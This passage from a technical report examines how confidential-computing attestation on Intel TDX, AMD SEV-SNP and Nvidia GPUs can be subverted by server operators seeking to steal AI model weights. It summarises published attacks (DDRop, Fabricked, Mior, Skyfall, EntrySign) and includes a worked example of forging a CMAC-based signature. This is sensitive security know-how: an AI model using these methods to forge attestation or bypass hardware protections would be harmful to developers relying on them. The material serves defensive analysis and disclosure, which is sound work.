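An obvious remedy is to tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes a design for networks in which many independent companies supply servers. Software on each server obtains the Nvidia report and puts it, along with details that identify the server, into the part of the TDX quote free for the VM's own data. Intel's signature chain then covers both reports. The design also checks servers repeatedly while they run, and aims to stop a supplier from copying an encrypted disk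 to another machine or replaying old evidence from elsewhere.

This makes it harder to swap in another GPU's report as long as the quote is genuine. It doesn't protect against someone with a stolen PCK, who can forge the whole quote, including that part.

Nvidia could instead have the GPU sign the identity of the VM it serves. A borrowed report would then fail, but the attacker could still attach a genuine GPU and read its session keys from the unprotected VM. Borrowing a report mainly saves the attacker from having to attach a genuine GPU.

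### The argument over physical access

AMD and Intel responded that their threat models exclude physical interposers, a position they have held consistently. Johnson and colleagues described the limits of Intel's encryption more than four years before TEE.fail, which confirmed what their paper implied.

Chuang and colleagues do not dispute the exclusions in the vendors' documents, but they object that many services make promises that don't match them. The vendors assume that a server is in a data centre whose operator protects it, while services often adopt TEEs so that their customers won't have to trust the operator. Blockchain networks depart furthest from the vendors' assumption, since many let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, provided it passes attestation. WireTap recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members.

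Even technical sources can easily mislead customers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page describes TDX as protecting VMs from "the host and physical attacks", but omits the limits that Intel sets out. Georgia Tech's summary of TEE.fail lists training proprietary AI models and protecting end-to-end encrypted chats among the uses of TEEs. In both uses, the operator may be the party that customers want to keep out.

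Schneier and the researchers are right when the operator is the adversary. The vendors' reply is stronger for a large cloud company that guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its staff were caught tapping servers. Valuable model weights might have justified spending $170,000 all along, but now that the equipment costs under $1,000, a single technician or a small hosting company could afford it.

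TEE.fail required physical access to install the interposer and control of the host to run a modified operating system, so it cannot be carried out over the internet. When it was published, nobody was known to have used the attack outside the experiments. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged quote has a valid signature and a victim might never notice it.

An attacker also doesn't need physical access to the developer's server. They can extract a PCK from a server they have bought, as with AMD's Zen 3 chips, and forge quotes for machines elsewhere. This works only if the developer accepts a quote from a processor it has never seen. Many relying parties would, because a standard quote identifies the processor that signed it but not where that processor is.

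## Forged attestation reports signed by genuine keys

An attacker can also get a false attestation report without stealing a key. When a confidential VM starts, trusted code measures it and stores the measurement in a record that the chip keeps for that VM. When the VM later requests a report, the chip signs the measurement in that record. An attacker who can change the record before then can get a false measurement signed with the chip's genuine key.

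In 2026 researchers forged attestation reports signed by genuine keys on Intel servers with an attack called DDRop and on AMD servers with one called Mior. Both companies keep the records behind these reports in the server's ordinary memory modules, so they are only as safe as that memory.

Suppose an administrator starts a VM that contains a back door and gives it the measurement of the developer's VM. Every check passes, and the key server releases the key to the weights. The TEE may be working perfectly, but it is running the attacker's software. Tying the GPU's report to the processor's quote doesn't help, because the rogue VM can attach a genuine GPU and include that GPU's report in the quote.

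Someone who falsifies measurements needs a real server and has to control it for each forged report, whereas someone who steals a key can sign reports on any computer, even for machines that don't exist. The vendor also has less to repair after falsified measurements, because the key is still secret and doesn't need replacing. But revocation lists do little against this attack, since there is no leaked key to list.

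### DDRop and the missing guarantee of freshness

Memory has freshness if the processor can tell that the data it reads is the latest version written to that address. Encryption alone doesn't provide this, because an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from reaching the page, the owner later reads the old line and has no reason to doubt it.

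The first version of SGX ensured memory freshness with a tree of check values, which Intel later dropped to support larger protected memory and improve speed. Today's server technologies (Intel's SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP) all lack this protection.

Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google built an interposer that makes DDR5 memory discard selected writes. A memory module normally discards any command that arrives with a transmission error and alerts the processor. The interposer deliberately causes an error and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development.

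The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5. TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. Battering RAM interfered with it by redirecting addresses, which DDR5's new command format prevents. DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server to install the interposer. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, as long as the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS.

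### A false measurement on Intel TDX

Each confidential VM has page tables, which translate the addresses its software uses into physical memory locations. A hypervisor that could edit these tables could tamper with the VM, so TDX encrypts them and has Intel's software module manage them. When a VM needs another table, the hypervisor provides a page of memory and the module fills it with empty entries.

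De Meulemeester and colleagues ran their own confidential VM on the server. They left prepared data in a page of memory, had the module turn that page into a table for their VM, and dropped the module's writes. The prepared data stayed in place and decrypted into working table entries. This step worked every time and let their VM reach any location in the server's memory.

The researchers used this access to forge a measurement. TDX encrypts each VM's record with that VM's key, so their VM could write to its own record just as it could to the rest of its memory. The VM replaced its own measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When it then asked for a report, Intel's module returned a valid report containing the false measurement.

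The researchers also attacked another user's VM. Its record is encrypted with a different key, so anything they wrote there decrypted to random noise. But a single bit in the record controls whether the VM allows debugging, and random noise has a 50% chance of setting it, so an attacker needs two attempts on average. With debugging on, the hypervisor can obtain the victim's memory unencrypted, including any weights or keys in it. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, so the victim kept running and its attestation status didn't change.

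How much of this works depends on which of TDX's two integrity modes the server uses. The default, logical integrity, only marks the memory that belongs to confidential VMs, so it can't stop one confidential VM from corrupting another's memory. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a check value to each line of memory, and that value no longer matches if another VM has written to the line with its own key.

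| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| False measurement for the attacker's own VM | Works | Works |
| Debugging switched on in another VM | 50% chance per attempt | Prevented by the check values |

Neither mode provides freshness, because an old line still matches its old check value. The stronger mode is useful to a developer whose VM is already running on the server, but it doesn't help the developer tell that VM from an impostor. The key server has to do that before it releases anything.

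### What DDRop showed on AMD

On AMD servers, DDRop can make a SEV-SNP VM keep using old data, but the researchers report forging an attestation only for Intel TDX. AMD's reports may also be vulnerable to dropped writes, because AMD also keeps its measurements in memory without freshness protection.

Stale data can be harmful even when the attestation report is true. For instance, a program might keep accepting a password that its owner has just cancelled.

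Neither vendor promises to stop replay by a physical attacker, so DDRop demonstrates a known gap. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD responded to a similar report from several researchers, including De Meulemeester, about attackers with access to the motherboard. AMD planned no fix because the attack was outside its threat model, the same reason it gave for not fixing TEE.fail.

De Meulemeester and colleagues object, as Schneier did, that confidential computing is supposed to keep out the cloud provider too. To forge measurements, an attacker could also use their own server, as they could with a stolen PCK.

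### The table that protects AMD's records

On AMD servers, the record for each VM holds its measurement and debugging setting. The secure processor encrypts the record, but only the Reverse Map Table (RMP) stops the hypervisor from overwriting it with other ciphertext. The RMP lists the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory and what each party may do with it, and the hardware checks it before allowing access.

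The RMP is also in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it once the table is complete. But the entries can't protect the table before they exist, a problem Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call a catch-22 in *RMPocalypse*. AMD has the secure processor set up the table while separate barriers block all other access to it.

The two researchers, from ETH Zurich, found that the barriers left a brief moment during set-up when an attacker could still write to the table. According to the attack's website, *RMPocalypse*, a single 8-byte write was enough to compromise the whole table. The researchers could then forge attestation reports and switch on debugging every time they tried. The flaw affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that AMD had released fixes.

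### Fabricked

By then AMD already knew of a second way to compromise the table, which Schlüter, Wech and Shinde had reported in August 2025. Their attack, described in *FABRICKED* (2026), sends the secure processor's writes to the wrong place.

An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries each read or write either to the memory modules or to a device, such as a network card. The BIOS sets up part of the routing because it has information about which devices are on the motherboard. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that this is reasonable on an ordinary server because the owner trusts the BIOS and the hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP, both are untrusted, yet both could still change the routing.

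AMD had guarded against the obvious version of this attack. The secure processor sets the routes to the memory modules before the main cores start, and the researchers could not change those routes at any stage. They could change the routes to devices, where SEV-SNP keeps nothing important. When they made a device route cover addresses that belonged to memory, the main cores still read the correct values from memory, but the secure processor's requests followed the device route.

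During set-up, the researchers overrode the routing for the RMP's addresses so that the secure processor's writes to the table were lost. Set-up still finished without an error. The table kept what the hypervisor had written there earlier, including permission for the hypervisor to keep editing it.

The rest of the attack resembled DDRop. To switch on debugging, the hypervisor overwrote the encrypted setting with different values until the secure processor accepted a debugging command. Each try had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds. The longest run took 21 tries, which is surprisingly many if the tries were independent. The victim can't detect failed tries.

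To forge a measurement, the researchers started a harmless VM and saved the encrypted measurement from its record. They then started a malicious VM and wrote the saved value into its record just before it requested a report. The secure processor encrypts these records with the same key until the server restarts, so the hypervisor can reuse a saved value even though it cannot read it. The attack worked every time.

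Schlüter and colleagues blame two faults. The secure processor's firmware never checked that the BIOS had locked the device routes, so the researchers' modified BIOS could leave them unlocked. The fabric also let device routes override memory routes for the secure processor. The researchers could not tell whether the second fault was a hardware bug or intended behaviour, or whether correcting it would require new chips. They expected a firmware fix for the first fault to be enough to stop the attack, provided the firmware also checked for overlapping routes after locking them.

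AMD took that approach. In AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), a bulletin published on April 14, it describes the cause as a missing check of the lock. It also lists the lowest version number of the SEV firmware that a relying party should accept:

| Server processors | Fix released | Lowest version number to accept |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | December 2, 2025 | 29, plus a flag showing that the fix is active |
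| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | December 15, 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | November 26, 2025 | 5 |

The bulletin's summary refers to "some Zen 5-based products", although its table includes fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD scored the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting harm to integrity but none to confidentiality. Since the researchers could read all of a victim's memory, that score seems too low for anyone who uses SEV-SNP to keep model weights secret.

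### Staleus

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a way to make the secure processor itself work with stale data, without an interposer. Processor cores keep recent data in their caches and write it to memory later. Normally the hardware checks the caches whenever another part of the chip reads memory, so that every part gets the newest version. The hypervisor could turn this check off for the secure processor by changing a setting.

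The secure processor could then read an old value from memory while a newer one was still in a cache. A cache also sometimes wrote its contents back to memory and erased something the secure processor had just written. The researchers used these effects to forge VM records and switch on debugging without modifying the BIOS, with complete success on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.

Like DDRop, Staleus is a failure of freshness, but it came from a setting that software could change, and AMD accepted it as in scope. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* acknowledges that the attack could undermine the integrity of SEV-SNP VMs.

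### Mior

In November 2026 a team at ETH Zurich, including some of the people behind the earlier attacks, disclosed Mior. According to *Mior* (2026), the attack again corrupts the routing so that the secure processor fails to set up the RMP properly. This time the writes go to a device the attacker controls.

The team chose a graphics card with its own memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team believes the secure processor reads values back to check that its writes arrived. A route that led nowhere would fail that check, but the card could return the values it had received. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could change the table's protections.

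The team switched on debugging in a confidential VM that did not allow it, then read and wrote the VM's memory with the secure processor's own commands. This worked in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs. The team also forged attestation reports. It overwrote the measurement stored for a malicious VM with one taken from a harmless VM, and the secure processor then signed reports containing the false value. Both attacks worked with Ciphertext Hiding turned on.

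All the tests used one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable, but couldn't test them because it had no equipment that let it modify their BIOS. The result is much weaker evidence about these older generations than about other chips with the same design and firmware as the EPYC 9135. For those chips it is good evidence, because the attack, unlike voltage glitching, doesn't depend on physical variation between chips.

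Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable PCIe card. An operator of AI servers can meet these requirements fairly easily, because it already controls the hypervisor and often the BIOS. For the card, it could presumably use one of its many GPUs, left out of confidential mode, or another kind of card.

Some motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by their maker. Schlüter and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP does not depend on this protection and that large cloud companies often have their own motherboards. The developer can't rely on the signature check, because SEV-SNP does not verify the BIOS.

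### What the vendors can repair

AMD explicitly treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted, so Mior violates AMD's own security guarantee. AMD therefore has to fix the flaw, which it can do through firmware updates. It lists SEV firmware with a fix dated August 12, 2026. It also planned to send server makers new platform firmware for their BIOS updates in December, with fixes for embedded processors to follow. The Hacker News reported the attack on November 13, before the platform firmware was due.

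The fixes for the earlier attacks do not cover Mior. The team says Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the attack worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix. A developer who checks only for that fix could therefore still accept a vulnerable server.

AMD's versioned attestation keys can help developers shut out servers that haven't been patched against Mior. The attack deceives the secure processor but doesn't take over its firmware, so the attacker can't claim to be running a newer version. If AMD raises the firmware's version number with a fix, developers can require the new number. This depends on AMD's fused secret staying secret, so it gives no assurance on a Zen 3 chip from which someone has extracted it.

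No firmware version protects against DDRop in the same way. Intel might be able to block the route through new page tables, for instance by having its module check that each table reached memory, but the processor still couldn't recognise old data elsewhere. To fix this, Intel and AMD would have to add freshness checks to their memory encryption, which would somewhat reduce speed and capacity.

Mior is more serious in one respect, because an administrator might carry it out remotely on many servers, while DDRop requires someone to open each one. DDRop is harder to deal with in the long run, because the developer can't wait for a patch or check for one and has to depend on whoever guards the hardware.

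AMD will probably have to patch more flaws like Mior. The interconnect's configuration is spread over dozens of components, and the ETH Zurich researchers argue in *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* that nobody can test or formally verify all of it. The overview also describes BreakFAST, an attack that redirects the secure processor's writes to other parts of the chip.

Intel has not faced a similar series of attacks, but this is weak evidence that TDX is better designed. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's routing but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published source code that helped them find the flaw. They mention a Google Project Zero review that found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious BIOS, but the reviewers complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

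Fixing such a flaw also makes disclosure difficult. AMD has to give operators the fix before the flaw becomes public so that they can protect their customers in time, but the operator is the attacker that confidential computing is meant to stop. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. AMD released the server fixes for Fabricked in November and December 2025 but did not publish its bulletin until April 2026. For more than four months, a dishonest operator could have studied the updates to work out the flaw, while AI developers had no public notice of which firmware version to require.

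## AMD's flawed microcode signature check

In February 2025, researchers at Google disclosed a flaw they named EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), which let a server's operator change some of the code inside AMD's processors. A false measurement, such as the ones Mior produces, leaves that code as AMD wrote it. AMD's processors are supposed to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but the check relied on a weak hash, and the researchers found a way to make their own microcode pass as AMD's.

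AMD has since fixed the check and regained exclusive control over its microcode. Developers still have to trust AMD to use that control well.

### What microcode can do

A processor's circuits carry out simple instructions directly, such as adding two numbers. They carry out more complex ones as a series of smaller steps, and microcode is the list of those steps. The original microcode is in read-only memory, so vendors correct mistakes by issuing updates. According to *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), an AMD chip copies an update into a small patch memory and marks which original steps to replace. The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the machine must load the update again at every start.

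AMD released its first processors with updatable microcode in 1999 and kept the feature secret until outsiders exposed it in 2004. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) points out that AMD's K8 and K10 designs had so little protection that an attacker could install any microcode update. Later designs check a signature before installing an update.

Chen and Ahn (2014), in *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode*, warned that a malicious microcode update could add instructions or alter existing ones, including those for encryption and for running VMs. Memory encryption can't protect a confidential VM against this, because the processor has to decrypt the VM's data before working on it. Without changing the VM's measurement, malicious microcode could copy a key while the VM was using it, skip a check that keeps the hypervisor out, or make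 the random-number instruction return predictable numbers so that the hypervisor could guess the keys the VM generates.

### Why a weak hash lets altered code pass

To sign a file, a vendor hashes it and signs the hash with a private key. The processor hashes the file it receives and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature on that hash. Two files with the same hash can therefore share a signature. A good hash function makes such pairs infeasible to find.

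AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code, instead of a hash function. A message authentication code lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes made by anyone without the key. It doesn't protect against someone who has the key, and every Zen processor must contain the key to run the check. Google explained the problem in a March 2025 blog post, which Solar Designer (2025) quoted on a security mailing list in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

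A simplified version with single digits shows how a forger uses the key. Suppose the key is 3 and the running value starts at 0. For each digit of the message, the processor adds the digit to the running value, multiplies the sum by the key and keeps only the last digit as the new running value.

| | First digit | Running value | Second digit | Running value | Third digit | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
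| AMD's message | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Forged message | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The forger chose the first two digits freely, computed the running value as 0, and worked out that a final 6 would make the hash 8. Someone without the key couldn't have computed the running value or the last digit.

AES-CMAC does the same with 16-byte blocks. Apart from an adjustment at the end, each step computes *X*ᵢ = *E*(*X*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *M*ᵢ), where *X* is the running value, *M*ᵢ is the next block of the message, *E* is encryption with the key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. A forger with the key can also decrypt, which we write as *D*, and so can pick any value for *X*ᵢ and solve for the block that produces it, *M*ᵢ = *D*(*X*ᵢ) ⊕ *X*ᵢ₋₁. One such block cancels the effect of all the forger's other changes.

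The affected processors all used the same key, so an attacker needed to extract it from only one. Google suggested that an attacker could read the key from the chip with an electron microscope or deduce it from the chip's power consumption. The key that the researchers extracted from an old Zen 1 processor was the example key in the US standards agency's publication on CMAC. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

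Shen and Qin attacked the firmware loading in AMD's Zen 3 server chips, where AMD had made a similar mistake. The boot code checked the firmware decryption key using a shared secret that was identical in all of these chips. In both cases, a secret taken from one chip could help an attacker create forgeries that all the others would accept. A public-key signature with a sound hash avoids this because the chip holds nothing that helps an attacker forge a signature.

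### What the researchers demonstrated

AMD's design used AES-CMAC twice, once to recognise AMD's public key and once to hash the contents of the patch. The researchers defeated the first use by creating new public keys with the same hash as AMD's. A forger with the private half of such a key can sign anything. They defeated the second by making a patch that shared its signature with something AMD had signed.

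Security Affairs' *AMD fixed a flaw that allowed to load malicious microcode* quotes Google's advisory, which says the researchers could craft arbitrary malicious microcode patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. The researchers, Rizzo, Janke and colleagues, described in a conference talk how such patches change the behaviour of the processor's normal instructions. They released their tools so that others could write and install their own patches.

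To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the physical machine, outside any VM. A customer who rents an ordinary VM doesn't have these rights, but the operator's administrators do, and they don't need to open the server to use them. Google warned that an attacker could use the flaw against VMs protected by SEV-SNP. AMD agreed that a confidential VM could lose confidentiality and integrity, and rated the severity 7.2 out of 10.

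AMD's first bulletin left out Zen 5, so a developer who relied on it would have thought Zen 5 servers were safe. AMD added Zen 5 on April 7, 2025, two months after the disclosure, but the server firmware with the fix was not due until later that month. In August, *EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025) presented the attack as working on every generation from Zen to Zen 5.

Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on December 17. Google agreed to an exception to its usual policy and waited until February 3 to publish, holding back the details for another month. In January, before Google published, the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on its website. Tavis Ormandy, one of the five Google researchers who had reported the flaw, wrote that this was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch. He also called AMD "really excruciating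 to deal with" in a message in the oss-sec mailing-list archive.

### How the fix appears in attestation reports

The code that checks microcode updates is itself microcode, so AMD could replace the check without replacing any chips. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* had earlier tried this idea on older AMD designs, using one update to add a check on all later ones. The patch memory had too little space for public-key signatures, so that check also relied on a shared secret.

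AMD's new check uses what Google calls a custom secure hash function, which has probably had less outside scrutiny than a standard one such as SHA-256. An attacker who loaded malicious microcode before the fix could make the fix appear to install when it had not. AMD therefore also updated the secure processor, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any patch.

Developers can confirm the fix from the SEV firmware's version number in the attestation report. AMD lists these minimum versions for its servers:

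| Server processors | SEV firmware | Lowest number to accept in the report |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 1.55.29 | 24 |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | 1.55.40 | 23 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 1.55.59 | Not listed in the bulletin |

A developer who follows AMD's later advice on Fabricked already requires higher numbers than these for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Zen 1 and Zen 2 servers also received new microcode, but their reports can't reliably prove the fix is present, because their attestation keys stay the same after an update.

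SEV-SNP reports include a separate version number for microcode, and AMD uses that number for some other fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* covers a flaw that let a hypervisor manipulate a confidential VM, and tells relying parties to check that number, which matches the last two digits of the full microcode version. Developers therefore have to follow several AMD bulletins, whereas Intel's TCB recovery gives an overall status for the machine.

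In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Bachmeyer (2025), one participant asked how a VM could know that it was really verifying its attestation and not being fooled, and another answered that attestations carry cryptographic signatures. If a machine's microcode is malicious, a VM on it can't reliably check its own report, because that microcode would be running the check. But a developer can check the report on a separate computer, and the signature comes from the secure processor, which doesn't run the main cores' microcode. This reassurance doesn't apply to Zen 3 chips whose starting secret an attacker has extracted.

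### What AMD could sign

With the signature check fixed, only AMD can approve microcode for its processors. Developers therefore have to trust every update AMD will ever sign, as well as the chip itself.

Genuine updates can also remove protections. *New AMD Update Leaves Countless Users Vulnerable To Attacks* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported that AMD had removed an encryption feature from Ryzen processors through a firmware update. Ryzen chips are for personal computers, so this did not affect rented AI servers, but AMD could remove features from its server chips in the same way.

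Few people outside the vendors can examine the microcode updates they install. Red Hat passes processor updates on to its Linux customers but acknowledges in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over their contents. Intel's microcode is no more open than AMD's. *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, 2023) notes that manufacturers keep the details confidential, which prevents independent audits, and that they encrypt updates as well as signing them.

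An attestation report wouldn't expose a malicious update that AMD signed. The report includes the microcode's version number but not its hash, and AMD's attestation keys depend on the same version numbers. Shen and Qin mention that this lets AMD release several pieces of firmware under one number. If AMD signed a special version for a single data centre and gave it the usual number, the report would look the same as any other. Nvidia's GPUs report hashes of their firmware, so a developer could at least notice that a special version differed from the public one, unless Nvidia also published a false reference value.

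Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI on users' data. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple records every production build in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose software matches the log. Apple could still publish malicious software but couldn't easily send it to one target in secret. AMD would need to add hashes of its microcode to attestation reports before a similar log could cover the microcode.

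AMD could not steal a developer's weights with a signed update alone. Someone would also have to install the update on the right server and get the stolen data out. The server's operator could knowingly do both. The operator might also install the update in good faith, since operators routinely install updates they can't inspect, but AMD would then have to find its own way to extract the data.

### Stolen keys, insiders and government orders

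The EntrySign researchers proved that an outsider could load false microcode through AMD's flawed signature check. Rizzo and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had bypassed the equivalent check on Intel's Atom processors. In 2026, Ermolov used unauthorised microcode to extract a root key from an Intel chip.

An attacker who stole AMD's signing key could sign their own microcode without exploiting a flaw in the signature check. Stolen signing keys are a familiar problem in other kinds of software. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked certificates, with their private keys, that the company had used to sign Windows software, and criminals then used them to sign malware. Those keys could not sign GPU firmware, and companies usually guard their firmware keys more closely. To replace a stolen microcode key, AMD would have to get a new signature check onto every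 affected machine, much as it did for EntrySign.

A malicious employee might not need to steal the key if they could insert code into an update before the company signed it. In 2020, outsiders altered SolarWinds' software while the company was building it, and SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. An employee who works on microcode would start with better access than those attackers had, and fewer people outside the company could check the work.

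Governments may also try to compel a signature. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The software would have needed Apple's signature to run. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to comply. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies and could face similar orders. A developer outside the United States might reasonably worry more about this than about a dishonest technician.

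None of these cases involved microcode. They make theft, sabotage and compulsion credible routes to a malicious update, but they are poor evidence of how likely each one is. Developers have never seen a malicious update, but that is only slightly reassuring because they can examine so little of any update.

### Skyfall and the secrecy of microcode

In November 2026, in the same week as Mior, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed an attack that leaked a confidential VM's data and AMD's decrypted microcode patches. Their paper, *SKYFALL*, describes the attack, and AMD tracks the flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

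The attack exploits a shortcut in the level-one cache. Each piece of data can be in one of several places, and the processor guesses which one from a short hash of the data's address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it finishes checking the full address. Attacks published in 2025 relied on hash matches between virtual addresses, which are the addresses programs use. The Skyfall team found that AMD's processors also compute these hashes for physical addresses and for memory inside the processor. An attacker can therefore choose an ordinary address whose hash matches that of a secret's location, and read the secret through timing.

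The Hacker News explains how this exposes a confidential VM. The hypervisor deliberately makes the VM fail to start after the processor has copied part of the VM's saved state into the cache. The processor then skips its usual clean-up, so the hypervisor can read what remains. The team recovered a VM's register contents and a disk-encryption key. It had modified the test VM to pause while the key was in the registers, which made the attack easier. A real attacker could instead use a known technique to run the VM one step at a time until the key appeared. A developer's VM may well keep its model weights on a disk encrypted with such a key.

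AMD released microcode for Skyfall, dated August 12, and planned to send server makers the platform firmware in November. Developers again have to rely on a signed update they can't inspect.

The team also recovered decrypted patches, which showed the limits of keeping microcode secret. Encryption makes it harder for attackers to compare an old patch with a new one and find the flaw that AMD has just fixed. But the processor has to decrypt a patch to use it, and a single leak can reveal the contents to everyone. A sound signature check keeps out false microcode even if attackers can read the patches, so AMD could publish its microcode without losing that protection.

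Publishing code helps attackers look for mistakes, but so far it has also helped researchers report them. Shen and Qin recount that AMD and Google found several vulnerabilities when they reviewed the secure processor's firmware. After AMD published part of that firmware in 2023, the researcher Tom Dohrmann found more, some caused by typos. Microcode contains mistakes too. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed a missing bounds check that could let a malicious VM write to the host's memory.

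For now, outsiders often depend on AMD's security flaws to study its microcode. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes using EntrySign on unpatched processors to examine the original microcode and build tools for writing new code. Researchers can keep doing this on old machines they leave unpatched, but not on processors with AMD's fix.

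## Revocation and location checks after attestation keys leak

When a vendor can't repair a chip whose attestation key has leaked, it can still revoke the key's certificate. Intel had to do this in the autumn of 2025, after the TEE.fail researchers set up a public bot that issued forged quotes signed with a genuine Intel key and supplied a sample program for checking them.

Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. It asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their copy of the PCK list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, twelve days after TEE.fail became public. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes. Intel warned that the sample program would still accept them because it came with an older copy of the list.

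A verifier with an old copy of the revocation list has no reason to reject a quote forged with a leaked key, because revocation doesn't change the quote's signature. Intel offers data centres a caching server for certificates and other verification material, and a dishonest operator could use its cache to hand out an old list, just as it could supply an outdated TCB info file. Developers should therefore download the list from Intel themselves.

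### Restoring a machine whose key leaked

Intel's notice included instructions for verifiers but none for the owner of a server whose key had leaked. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, a customer called Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports, how long they take and whether they require a full TCB recovery. Elod pointed out that a thief could extract the key months or years before a server is installed, for instance from a second-hand processor. Nobody had replied by November 29.

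Intel's documentation for servers with several processors describes a possible remedy, the SGX factory reset. It deletes the shared root key behind the PCK, so the processors generate a random replacement at the next start and the server registers with Intel as a new machine. Someone who stole the old PCK should learn nothing about the new one. Intel presents the reset as a way to recycle servers and doesn't discuss leaked keys.

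A reset doesn't revoke the old PCK's certificate, though. The new owner of a second-hand server could reset it and have a sound machine, while the previous owner kept forging quotes with the old PCK.

Revoking the PCK may not be enough either if the thief still has the server, because they could reset it, register it again and extract the new key. Intel can prevent this by also revoking the processor's registration certificate, since its registration service refuses any server containing a processor whose certificate has been revoked. Intel's notice about the bot mentions only the PCK list, so it is unclear whether Intel also revoked the registration certificate. Doing so would seriously harm an honest owner, who could no longer register the processor as part of a new machine.

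### Thefts that nobody reports

Intel could revoke the bot's key because the researchers had said publicly that they had it. A criminal would keep quiet about a stolen key, and quotes forged with it would look like genuine ones. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it to its security team, but a victim would first need a reason to suspect it.

Seeing the same processor in two places could reveal that its attestation key was stolen, but a thief who wants one developer's weights may need only one forged quote. The change from Intel's old attestation service to local checking reduced developers' dependence on Intel, but it has probably made such thefts harder to detect. The old service received all the quotes it checked, while developers who check quotes themselves see only their own.

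For these reasons, revocation is better at limiting further use of a stolen key than at preventing the first theft of weights. It works best against a key that a thief sells or uses repeatedly.

### What each vendor can revoke, and who pays

The vendors' certificates allow them to withdraw trust from a single chip, a firmware version or a whole product line:

| What loses trust | Intel | AMD | Nvidia | Who bears most of the cost |
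|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip or server | Can revoke its PCK certificates | Could stop issuing its VCEK certificates, but saved copies would still work unless developers block the chip's identity | Can revoke the GPU's certificate through OCSP, its online status service | The owner of the hardware |
| A firmware version | Can mark it out of date in TCB info | Can publish a higher minimum version for developers to enforce | Could revoke the certificate behind its reference measurements | Operators, who have to install updates |
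| A product line | Can stop supporting it, so that it fails under later TCB info | Could revoke the intermediate key for that generation | Could revoke the certificate for that GPU model | Operators, who have to replace hardware, and their customers |

According to Intel's certificate specification, a machine has a different PCK for each TCB version. Intel has to revoke the certificate of each PCK that may have leaked, so retiring a single machine can take several revocations.

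The vendor decides what to revoke, but revocation mostly harms others. The vendor loses little by revoking one certificate, even when a technician stole the key and the server's owner did nothing wrong. Retiring a product line would anger many customers at once, which gives the vendor a reason to delay.

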